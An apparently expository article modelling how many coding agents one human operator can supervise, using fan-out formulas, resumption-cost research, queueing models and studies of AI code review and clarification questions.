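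Agents have become good at finding bugs in code review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked agents to review past changes that had introduced a bug people later confirmed, without telling them there was one. On public code, the best agent named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. It found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed before merging, but missed about a fifth of those they had caught. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

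A high detection rate does not necessarily save the operator time, because someone has to read the comments and decide which are right. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. In an older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers averaged 42 minutes by hand and 56 minutes when they started from a review by ChatGPT, though the difference was not statistically significant. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted defects. Today's agents would probably find more defects, but people would still have to check their comments.

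In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of programmers said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said it had made it slower. Yet those who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. This suggests that the time saved has not been enough to offset the extra code. It does not show that AI slows reviewers down, because people with the most to review may be the most likely to try it.

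Summaries seem to help with part of reviewing. Respondents in the same survey said that descriptions now lack necessary context less often, but that authors are more often unable to explain their own changes, so a reviewer may have nobody who can answer questions. Passing tests are also weaker evidence that a change works than they appear to be. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke how most people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

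Meta has tried letting authors approve their own AI-written changes with the help of such tools. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarizes what a change's author wanted, scores how far the code departs from it, and highlights the parts that most need a person's attention. When authors confirmed that their changes were correct, 76% of those changes merged without waiting for a colleague's review. Meta attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Both rates are low, though one would expect changes selected for self-review to be safer than average.

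Self-review saves the colleague's time but not the operator's, unless the operator reads only the highlighted parts. That would be risky with the version Meta tested. On 208 changes with known problems, its top five highlights included the location of a real defect only about 10% of the time. Meta's test used an older model and scored highlights against reviewers' comments, so it is not comparable with Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Still, the gap between 10% and 72% is a reason for operators to test a reviewing agent on their own code before reading less of it.

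Even a good reviewing agent helps only when runs are long enough. Suppose one halves b to 0.05, but the operator needs 5 minutes per run to read its comments, which raises a from 4 minutes to 9. The limit on fan-out rises from 11 to 21. For 8-hour runs, fan-out rises from 10.2 to 15.5, but for half-hour runs it falls from 5.3 to 3.9. Fan-out is the same with or without the agent when runs last 100 minutes, because the review time saved then equals the 5 minutes of extra reading. Long runs tend to produce large changes, however, and Yang and colleagues found that agents are worse at catching bugs in larger and more varied changes, so the reviewing agent would be least reliable on the long runs where the operator depends on it most.

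## The cost of returning to an agent after attending to others

An operator who returns to an agent after half an hour with others must remember what they asked it to do and what they have already decided about it before they can start answering or reviewing. The estimates so far omit this time, called the resumption cost. It belongs in interaction time because the operator cannot serve any other agent meanwhile.

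Goodrich, Quigley and Cosenzo extended the fan-out model in 2005 to cover switching costs and teams of unlike robots, according to Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. A simple way to include the cost is to add a constant c to every interaction:

FO = 1 + NT / (IT + c)

With a neglect time of 30 minutes and an interaction time of 6 minutes, fan-out is 6 when c, the recall time per visit, is zero. It falls to 4.75 when c is 2 minutes and to 3.5 when c is 6 minutes. After rounding down, the team shrinks from six agents to four in the first case and three in the second.

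Whether c needs adding depends on how the researcher measured interaction time. Crandall and colleagues timed operators who were returning from other work, so their interaction times already included some recall, and adding c would count it twice. Times measured with an operator who works with only one agent don't include that recall, so c needs adding. An operator can estimate c by timing the same kind of request in both situations. If it takes 6 minutes when they have stayed with the agent and 8 when they return from another, c is 2 minutes.

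### Why a suspended task takes time to recover

The usual explanation is the memory-for-goals theory of Altmann and Trafton (2002). A goal here is a small intention, such as checking whether a new test covers empty files. The more recently and often people have used a goal, the more easily they can retrieve it. While they work on something else, the suspended goal fades and the new task's goals are fresher. Cues around them, such as an error message still on the screen, help them recall the old goal. Altmann and Trafton built a simulation on these principles and fitted it to data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and must remember a chain of intermediate moves.

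According to the theory, people take longer to resume a task after a longer absence. Experimenters test this by measuring resumption lag, the time between a person's return to a task and their first action. Hodgetts and Jones report that people solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, resumed more slowly after an 18-second interruption than after a 6-second one. In related experiments, they found that a more complex interruption also slowed people down. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found both effects in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. The two effects interacted, which the researchers explain by rehearsal, because people can keep reminding themselves of the old goal during an easy interruption.

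All of these delays last seconds. In *Souffleur* (2026), a study of voice conversations with an AI agent, people resumed about 3 seconds after an interruption of about a minute. The experiments are good evidence that resumption takes longer after a long or demanding absence, but an operator cannot use them to set a value for c in minutes. Their data stop at interruptions of about one minute, so the results should not be extrapolated to an absence of thirty minutes.

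### How long programmers take to start editing again

Research on programming gives figures on a more useful scale. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers using the code editors Eclipse and Visual Studio. An earlier conference version, with 85 programmers, explains the method. The researchers counted a new session after 15 minutes or more of inactivity and measured what they call edit lag, the time from the start of a session to the first change in the code.

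Programmers made an edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained any editing. In about 30%, the first edit took more than half an hour. Most programmers looked around before changing anything. Those who went back to the method (a named block of code) that they had edited last were quicker:

| Time to first edit | Continued in the last method edited | Looked elsewhere in the code first |
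|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |

The median is under 5 minutes in the first column of figures and between 5 and 15 in the second. (The groups overlap, since some programmers looked elsewhere and then returned to the same method.)

Parnin and Rugaber treat these times as an upper bound on how long it takes to resume a task. They could not tell from their logs whether a programmer was resuming an old task or thinking about a new one, and they suspect that many of the longest lags were spent debugging. Some gaps in the recording may not have been breaks, because the editor does not record a programmer searching the web for a code example.

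Programmers are often said to need 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber trace this figure to van Solingen's research at several software companies. In their own data, some programmers were editing within a minute and others took half an hour, so an average like this hides wide variation. They also cite field studies of office work by Czerwinski, Mark and O'Conaill, in which 57% of tasks were interrupted and people never resumed 40% of the interrupted tasks. People in these studies also found interrupted tasks harder and took twice as long over them. These figures show that interruptions are common and troublesome, but none of them measures the time lost in resuming a task. Interrupted tasks might take longer partly because long tasks are more likely to be interrupted.

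With c at 15 minutes, the example gives a fan-out of 2.4, so one person could supervise two agents. Fifteen minutes is probably too long for most visits, because an operator choosing between two approaches may need only the request and a few earlier decisions, while a programmer about to edit code needs a detailed picture of it.

### What changes when an agent has been doing the work

Programmers who return to their own code usually find it as they left it, but an agent keeps working while the operator is away, so the operator's memory of the work is outdated as well as faded. The operator also lacks the best cue in Parnin and Rugaber's data, the location of the last edit, because they made no edits. Parnin and Rugaber describe experiments in which a cue stopped helping once the experimenters changed it, even when the cue was only the position of the mouse pointer.

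On returning, the operator therefore has to learn new things as well as remember old ones. Reading what the agent has written in the last half hour is review, which an operator who had sat idle for that time would also have to do. Only recalling the request, the plan and earlier decisions counts toward c.

People who run several agents report that this recall is hard. In interviews for *ParallelPilot*, one of 14 experienced developers described getting absorbed in one window and then being unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Most of the developers ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. Before the study's experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions. Nearly all of these participants were fairly new to running agents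 in parallel, so practice might reduce the difficulty.

An operator returning to an agent also has to recall how far to trust it. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, a practitioner's account rather than a study, Osmani (2026) describes watching a new session closely and relaxing as it goes well. The operator has to maintain this judgment separately for each agent, and it fades while they are away. After losing track of it, Osmani rereads everything the agent has produced, which can take far longer than recalling the task. Osmani's limit is three or four agents, and fewer when the problems are unfamiliar.

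Part of the cost may arise before the operator returns. An agent can finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so a person who leaves it has to keep some attention on it while doing something else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Eleven said they switched to other work during waits, and several found that they stayed on it longer than they intended. Ten often stayed to watch the agent, which sometimes let them catch a mistake but mostly felt like wasted time.

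Larger datasets provide little information about the time lost to each switch. *Evolving with AI* (2026) counted how often programmers brought their code editor back to the front of the screen. The monthly count rose by 6.4 a month among users of AI tools and fell by 7.6 a month among non-users, yet about as many survey respondents thought AI had reduced their switching as thought it had increased it. These counts don't measure how long programmers took to resume work. None of the studies of agent users timed this either, so the values of c used here remain assumptions that an operator should replace with their own measurements.

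### When one more agent makes things worse

A constant c lowers the limit on team size, but in the simple model exceeding that limit does no harm, because the extra agents are idle. If c grows with the team, exceeding the limit does cause harm.

Returning to an agent may take longer when the operator supervises more of them. In the example, the operator is away from each agent for about 30 minutes whether there are two agents or five. With five, however, they deal with four other problems in that time instead of one, and the puzzle experiments suggest that people resume a task more slowly after demanding interruptions. In Olsen and Wood's test with faster robots, interaction effort was about 14% higher for each extra robot at work. If a 6-minute interaction lengthened in the same proportion, each extra agent would add a little under a minute. The robots' speed changed as well as their number,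 so this estimate is no more than an order of magnitude. In a simulated game of capture the flag, however, switching between actions delayed people no more when they supervised eight robots than when they supervised four.

Let c be one minute for each other agent in the team, so that c = n − 1 for a team of n. Assume too that an agent stops when it needs the operator and stays stopped until the operator has finished with it. A round then lasts as long as one agent's run and interaction, or as long as the operator needs to serve everyone, whichever is longer:

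average number at work = n × NT / max(NT + IT + c, n × (IT + c))

With four agents, c is 3 minutes. One agent's cycle takes 30 + 6 + 3 = 39 minutes, and serving all four takes 4 × (6 + 3) = 36 minutes. The round lasts for the longer of these times, 39 minutes, so an average of 4 × 30/39 = 3.1 agents are working. With five agents, c is 4 minutes. Serving all five takes 5 × (6 + 4) = 50 minutes, which is longer than one agent's 40-minute cycle, so the average falls to 5 × 30/50 = 3.0.

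| Agents in the team | At work if c = 0 | At work if c = 2 minutes | At work if c = n − 1 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

(An operator with a single agent has nothing to switch from, so c is zero in the first row.)

In the last column, adding a fifth agent makes the team slightly less productive. An operator with seven agents gets about as much done as with three and spends half of every interaction remembering. The operator might not notice, because they are constantly busy and have more agents on screen. If c rises by only half a minute for each additional agent, productivity peaks at five agents, with an average of 3.75 working at once.

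Robot research offers a separate reason to stay below the maximum. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, total performance was highest when the operator left half of their capacity unused, because they could then return to each robot before its performance had dropped far. The simulation had no switching costs, though. The benefit of spare capacity would be smaller for an operator who needs several minutes to catch up with an agent at every visit.

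### Notes, batching and fixed checking times

In a survey of 371 programmers, DeLine and Parnin (2010) found that programmers already rely on notes to resume their work (*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*). But few take the trouble to keep structured notes. Parnin and Rugaber report that of the 10,311 Eclipse users who opened the editor's task list in October 2008, 11 used it to record a subtask. Agents remove this obstacle because they can write a status note without taking any of the operator's time.

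Reading the note still takes time. If c is 6 minutes and a note that takes one minute to read cuts the remaining recall to 2 minutes, the total falls to 3 minutes and fan-out rises from 3.5 to 4.3. If c is only 2 minutes and the note saves one minute of recall, the operator gains nothing, because reading the note takes just as long.

The experiment in *ParallelPilot* gives the most direct evidence that notes help developers switch between coding agents. Its 16 developers worked on six small tasks in each of two 20-minute blocks. They used their usual kind of tools in one block, and in the other a system that planned the work, summarized each session and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. With the system, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, up from 2.31. Their rating of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.5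 to 2.7 on a seven-point scale.

The experiment tested the whole system at once, so the summaries may have contributed little of the effect. The researchers also warn that such short blocks may understate the time and effort needed to recover context, and nobody had to review the code. Developers felt no more in control of the agents than before. Some said that reconstructing each session themselves had kept them familiar with it, and that they knew the work less well once the system did it for them. Parnin and Rugaber mention a similar trade-off in earlier research, where written notes helped people recall a task but left them with less of the surrounding detail than mental notes did. A status note may therefore speed up answers to simple questions but slow down a later review.

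A display does not necessarily speed up resumption either. *Souffleur* tested a display designed to be read at a glance, and people took 1.10 times as long to resume with it as with an ordinary chat display. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.88, so the display could have made resumption considerably faster or slower.

Batching questions reduces how often the operator spends c. Suppose an agent needs 6 minutes of attention after every 30 minutes of work, and c is 6 minutes. If the agent can save its questions and work for an hour, the operator spends 12 minutes answering and 6 recalling, and fan-out rises from 3.5 to 1 + 60/18 = 4.3. If c were zero, fan-out would be 6 with or without batching. The gain depends on the agent having other useful work to do while a question waits. Gulati and colleagues found that the answer to a question about the goal soon loses its value, so these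 questions should interrupt the operator, while minor choices can wait. A visit also takes less time when the agent has just finished a part of the job, because the operator has less unfinished work to recall.

Giving one agent several unfinished jobs is different because the agent then has to switch between them. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents this way, and all of them solved fewer tasks at a higher cost than they did without switching. Selecting the relevant history and adding short summaries of each task's state raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points in one of the setups.

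Fixed checking times let an operator finish a thought and write a note before moving on. Osmani recommends a version of this in which the whole session has a set length and tasks are small enough to fit it. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) summarizes a study in which programmers' own decisions to switch disrupted their work more than outside interruptions did, although the programmers believed the opposite. This seems to favor a schedule over switching on impulse, but people often abandon a task because they are stuck, and such a task would be hard to resume anyway.

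Experiments with robots suggest otherwise. In *Task Switching and Single vs Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, operators who were told which robot to serve next did worse than the researchers had predicted. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible Guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues report that guidance based on a demonstrably better order of service did not improve results. They had earlier suggested that operators lose something when they do not choose the switch themselves. Operators who set their own timetable keep more of that choice, but these experiments did not test self-set timetables.

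With a timetable, an agent that stops just after a check also sits idle until the next one. Alerts avoid this delay. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 16 people in which operators were slower to deal with a stopped robot when it was more autonomous. A sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. A reasonable compromise is to let alerts interrupt the operator when an agent stops, and to check running agents at fixed times.

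It is better not to switch tasks during short runs. Suppose an agent will run for 3 minutes and c is 2 minutes for every task. An operator who leaves spends 2 minutes recalling another task and works on it for 1 minute, then needs 2 more minutes to pick up the first task again, while its agent is idle. Leaving is worthwhile only if the run lasts longer than the two resumption times combined, which is 4 minutes here. The median turn in Claude Code is much shorter, at 45 seconds.

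Pu and colleagues built a tool for such waits, a side chat where the user can think about the same task while the agent works. In a trial, 16 people spent less time away from the task and felt less scattered when using it. But they also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the tool's suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

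## Agents waiting for one busy operator

Even an operator who loses no time switching between agents cannot always reach an agent as soon as it stops. With a neglect time of 30 minutes and an interaction time of 6 minutes, six agents fill the operator's time exactly, but only if they stop one at a time, 6 minutes apart. Real runs vary in length. Suppose one agent stops at minute 20, another at minute 21, and no others until minute 40. The second agent waits 5 minutes while the operator deals with the first. The operator is then idle from minute 32 to minute 40, and cannot save those 8 minutes for the next time two agents stop close together. An estimate based on average times therefore overstates how many agents one person can keep working.

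### How much waiting lowered the estimates for unmanned aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out formula. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) They describe three reasons why a vehicle in trouble may have to wait:

- The operator is attending to it but is still working out what to do.
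- The operator is busy with another vehicle, so this one waits in a queue.
- The operator has not noticed that it needs help, which they call a loss of situation awareness.

Interaction time already includes the wait while the operator decides. The waits in the queue and before the operator notices add up to a waiting time, WT, which goes into the formula beside interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

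To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defenses. Each person flew two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. The displays ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

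Vehicles waited an average of 82 seconds during interactions, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Adding the waits to the simple formula lowered the predicted number of vehicles in the harder session by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

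Help from the software sometimes lengthened waits. One display highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, and in the harder session they left aircraft waiting unnoticed for significantly longer than people with the most automated display did.

The 36% and 67% are differences between two formulas. The experiment did not test either formula against the number of aircraft people could handle, since everyone flew four. The corrected formula also treats all waiting as time the operator has used. This is reasonable for waiting caused by unnoticed problems, because Cummings and Mitchell counted that waiting only while the operator was doing nothing else. But when a vehicle waits in the queue, the operator is helping another, and the formula already counts that help as interaction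 time. Queue length also depends on the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four does not apply to eight.

### The machine-repair model

Calculating the queue from the team size avoids this problem. Factory engineers have a standard model for doing so, in which one repairer looks after N machines that break down at random. Its terms translate directly:

| Factory | Software agents |
|---|---|
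| Machine | Agent |
| Repairer | Operator |
| Breakdown | A stop, whether the agent has finished, has a question or has hit an error |
| Running time between breakdowns | Neglect time (NT) |
| Repair time | Interaction time (IT) |

In the basic version, agents stop independently of one another, and the operator is always present and deals with one stop at a time. Running times and interaction times follow exponential distributions, so the chance that a run or an interaction ends in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The model has no silent failures, so an agent that has gone wrong but keeps running counts as working.

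Let p(n) be the share of the time that n agents are stopped, including the one the operator is dealing with. The other N − n agents are running and each stops at a rate of 1/NT, so the number stopped rises from n to n + 1 at a rate of (N − n)/NT. The operator finishes interactions at a rate of 1/IT, and each one brings the number back down. Over a long period, rises from n to n + 1 must be as frequent as falls from n + 1 to n:

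p(n) × (N − n)/NT = p(n + 1)/IT

Writing r for IT/NT gives p(n + 1) = (N − n) × r × p(n). Applying this repeatedly from n = 0 gives

p(n) = [N!/(N − n)!] × rⁿ × p(0)

The shares must add up to 1, so the probability that the operator is idle is

p(0) = 1 / (sum over n from 0 to N of [N!/(N − n)!] × rⁿ)

For six agents with NT = 30 minutes and IT = 6 minutes, r is 0.2. The seven terms of the sum are 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05, which add up to 5.21. The operator is idle 1/5.21 = 19% of the time and busy the other 81%, which is enough for 8.1 six-minute interactions an hour. Each interaction starts a run that lasts half an hour on average, so about 4.0 agents are running at any time. Of the other two, on average 0.8 are with the operator and 1.2 are waiting. A stopped agent waits about 8.5 minutes for the operator.

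If every task needs one interaction, the team finishes 8.1 tasks an hour. With perfectly spaced stops, the team would finish 10 an hour and keep five agents running.

| Agents | Operator busy | Agents running | Average wait per stop | Tasks per hour | Tasks per hour with no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 | 2.3 min | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 3.9 min | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.6 | 6.0 min | 7.2 | 8.3 |
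| 6 | 81% | 4.0 | 8.5 min | 8.1 | 10 |
| 7 | 88% | 4.4 | 11.8 min | 8.8 | 10 |
| 8 | 93% | 4.6 | 15.6 min | 9.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 98% | 4.9 | 25.1 min | 9.8 | 10 |

The loss is largest at six agents, the number the simple formula recommends. The sharp limit on team size also disappears. A seventh agent adds nothing when stops are perfectly spaced, but here it adds 0.7 tasks an hour because it sometimes stops when the operator would otherwise be idle. It also makes each stopped agent wait about 3 minutes longer.

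An operator might also prefer a smaller team because being too busy can hurt performance. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents keep the operator under that level, and five push the operator slightly over it.

Agents also wait when the operator hasn't noticed that they have stopped. In a survey before the *ParallelPilot* experiment, 11 of 16 developers said they had missed changes in an agent's status. In *ParallelPilot*'s interviews, people most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed an immediate response. If each stop goes unnoticed for 10 minutes, the effect in the model is the same as lengthening the time between an agent's calls on the operator from 30 minutes to 40, although the agent works for only 30 of them. With six agents, the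 average number running falls from 4.0 to 3.4, and output falls from 8.1 tasks an hour to 6.9. The operator is now busy only 69% of the time and may think there is room for another agent, but a reliable alert would be more useful.

### When some interactions take much longer than others

A few very long interactions can delay the whole team, even if the average stays at 6 minutes. In the next table, the six agents still stop at random, but interaction times vary differently.

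| Interaction times (mean 6 minutes) | Operator busy | Agents running | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 6 minutes | 85% | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Exponential, as in the basic model | 81% | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 2 minutes in 19 cases out of 20, 82 minutes in the other | 70% | 3.5 | 7.0 |

Random stops alone reduce output from 10 tasks an hour to 8.5. In the last row, most stops need only a quick answer, but during each 82-minute review the other five agents stop one after another and wait. The operator then deals with them quickly and runs out of work, so the operator is idle 30% of the time even though the agents spend so much time waiting.

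People's response times in coding sessions have a long tail. In *TraceLab* (2026), coding agents waited a median of 1.4 minutes for a person's next input, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 20.6 minutes. If the waits were exponentially distributed with the same median, a tenth would last more than 4.7 minutes. The mean wait in the data was 46.7 minutes, because people left some sessions open for hours or days. *TraceLab* labels these waits "human thinking", but they include time away from the session, so they are not interaction times.

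An operator can shorten other agents' waits by interrupting a long review to answer short questions, but then needs extra time to resume the review. Recent repair models include this choice. In *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (2026), the repairer can abandon a repair partway through to attend to another machine, and switching takes a random amount of time.

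Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that a long tail of task times can lengthen waits even when the average task time falls. They model people who review AI output and later repair the errors they missed. In one numerical example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain a missed error that later takes more than two hours to repair, so the average is 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. AI-assisted waits are shorter only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because the manual team is then close to overload.

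Tasks in this example keep arriving however long the queue is. With a fixed team of agents, the queue would grow less, because an agent that is already waiting for the operator cannot add another request.

### Stops that come together

The basic model assumes that agents stop independently. If all six stop at once, the last one waits 30 minutes and the average wait is 15. With regular run lengths this would happen only once, because the operator deals with the agents in turn, which spreads out their next stops. But agents may stop together repeatedly if they share a model or a service, or if the operator starts them all at the same moment.

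Agents also wait while the operator is away. If the operator leaves six running agents for an hour-long meeting, an average of 5.2 will have stopped by the end of it. The model covers only the waits that occur while the operator is at the desk, so an estimate for a whole day has to add the time agents spend stopped during meetings, lunch and other work.

### Agents that take on new work while they wait

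A stopped agent in the machine-repair model makes no further demands on the operator, which keeps the queue short. If it starts another task while it waits, it may soon have two questions waiting, then three. Six agents that are never idle generate 12 stops an hour, but an operator who needs 6 minutes for each can handle only 10. The backlog grows by two an hour, so 16 tasks are waiting after an eight-hour day. The agents run all day, but the operator still finishes only 10 tasks an hour, the same as with six agents that wait for answers and stop at perfectly spaced times.

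The operator can keep up with four such agents. They generate 8 stops an hour, almost the same output as six agents that wait for answers, but the average wait at each stop rises from 8.5 minutes to 24. This delay may be harmless for a finished change. It is more harmful for a question about the goal, because Gulati and colleagues found that the answer soon loses its value.

### Operators who hurry

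The model also assumes that the operator takes just as long over each interaction when five agents are waiting as when none are. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a rational reviewer would not. A minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so reviewing costs more when the queue is long. In their model, the reviewer skips any draft whose estimated chance of error is below

θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of reviewing time, including the delay to other tasks, κ is how quickly reviewing removes errors, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. Drafts above this threshold still receive some review, but less of it as θ rises.

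In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common. The extra reviewing lengthened the queue, and the threshold for reviewing a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer therefore skipped drafts with a one-in-four chance of error, even though errors had become more frequent. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters for illustration, so the percentages are not predictions. But reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied seem to have behaved similarly, commenting on a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew.

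Hurrying can take more of the operator's time than it saves. Suppose careful checking makes an interaction last 6 minutes and leaves a 5% chance of an error that later takes 30 minutes to fix. The expected total is 6 + 0.05 × 30 = 7.5 minutes. If hurrying shortens the interaction to 4 minutes but raises the chance of error to 15%, the total is 4 + 0.15 × 30 = 8.5 minutes. Interaction times recorded on a busy day would reflect the drop from 6 to 4 minutes but not the extra repair time, making a larger team look feasible.

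### What an agent should do while it waits

An agent that has asked the operator a question can wait for the answer, do other work, or tell the operator what it is assuming and continue. The best choice depends on how long the answer will take and how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

Let W be the expected wait in minutes, p the probability that the assumption is wrong, and D the cost of undoing the wrong work, measured in minutes of an agent's running time. Waiting costs W. If the agent continues and the assumption is right, it loses nothing. If the assumption is wrong, it loses the W minutes of work and the cost of undoing them. The agent should therefore continue if

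p × (W + D) < W, or p < W / (W + D)

D includes any extra time the operator spends on the correction. In the running example, 6 minutes of attention start 30 minutes of work, so each minute of a fully occupied operator's time supports 5 minutes of agent work. Suppose a wrong assumption wastes 5 minutes of the agent's time and takes 3 extra minutes of the operator's. D is then 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 minutes. With the six-agent team's 8.5-minute wait, the agent should continue if the chance of being wrong is below 8.5/28.5, or about 30%. With a 2.3-minute wait and the same D, the limit is about 10%.

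The limit rises with the wait only if D stays the same. Usually D grows too, because the agent does more work based on the assumption. If undoing the work takes as long as doing it, D equals W and the limit is 50% for any wait. Some steps, such as deleting customer data or sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, D is so large that the agent should wait however long the queue is.

The condition also requires the operator to see the agent's assumption within W minutes. If the agent doesn't mention it, a mistake may go undetected for hours. If it takes 180 minutes for someone to find the mistake and D is still 20, the agent should continue only if the chance of being wrong is below 8.5/200, or about 4%. (This ignores the operator time saved by not asking.) Coding agents often do make unstated assumptions. *ClarEval* (2026) tested them on ambiguous instructions and found that the most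 common failure, when the agent had only one turn, was to ignore the ambiguity and write code for the most likely reading. It also counts announcing an assumption instead of asking as a failure. That is fair if nobody can correct the agent, but an announced assumption does much less harm when an operator will read it a few minutes later.

Some evidence suggests that answers received during the work set an agent back more than this condition allows for. *SWE-Clar* (2026) had two models build software for a simulated client. The models either asked all their questions before coding or could keep asking as they worked. One model passed 30 tasks only when it asked everything first and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other, the figures were 29 and 3. One explanation in *SWE-Clar* is that new answers repeatedly changed what the agent had already understood and decided. An operator can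 avoid some of this by answering an agent's questions before it starts coding, and only then turning to another agent.

While waiting for an answer, an agent can often do better by working on other parts of the same task than by assuming the answer. If it has 6 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the answer and the wait is exactly 8.5 minutes, it loses only 2.5 minutes by waiting. Once that work is done, the limit for continuing on an assumption falls to 2.5/22.5, or 11%. Starting a different task is less attractive, since *Switch-SWE* found that agents solved fewer tasks when they had to switch between them.

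*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyzes the case in which an agent can also search for the answer, for example in past records. An agent with nothing else to do may do best to search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with other work left should sometimes ask at once, because the operator can answer while the agent works. In one example, where a search succeeds half the time, the chance that the operator has to answer is 50% if the agent has no other work and 75% if it does, although the agent acts optimally in both cases. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent is using the operator's time well.

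Wang and colleagues also prove that no fixed ranking of individual questions is always best. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the operator should answer A. If a third task arrives that only the operator can resolve, the operator should instead answer B while A's agent searches the records, because the agent will probably find the answer and leave the operator free for the third task.

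In simulations with three or four tasks, the paper's method for coordinating questions had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of this reduction came from deciding well for each task separately. Accounting for how questions delay one another lowered the cost by only a further 1%, though this reached 12% with 48 tasks. The paper did not consider letting agents continue on a guess, and its trial with real language-model agents used a script in place of a person.

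### Whether to ask at all

A question also takes time that the operator could have given to other agents. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of a clarification as the expected loss without it minus the cost of getting it. Part of that cost is the delay to everyone else in the queue, which Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include in their rule for sending a language model's answers to a human expert. The system should send an answer for review only if

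expected cost of an error > cost of the review + expected cost of the added congestion

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10 units and the model is right 80% of the time, so using its answer unchecked has an expected loss of 2. A review adds a loss of 1, plus any loss from delays. If the queue is empty and delays add 0.5, the total is 1.5, so the system should send the answer to the expert. If several items are waiting and delays add 1.5, the total is 2.5, so the system should use the model's answer unchecked.

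Like a hurried reviewer, this rule lets more errors through when the operator is busy. It also needs a good estimate of how often the model is right, and only reviewed answers provide evidence about that. If the initial estimate is too high, the system may stop requesting reviews, and the estimate will never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues address this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, which makes the system request more reviews at first.

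*Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) studies a similar choice after an agent's work fails a test. The agent can attempt a repair immediately or wait for an expert to diagnose the fault. An attempt either removes the need for the expert or provides evidence about the fault. In a simulated expert queue based on recorded repair attempts on 177 software defects, selective use of expert diagnosis raised the share of tasks finished on time by 3.3 percentage points compared with automatic repair alone. After costs, the gain was 1.9%, and it was uncertain across the software projects.

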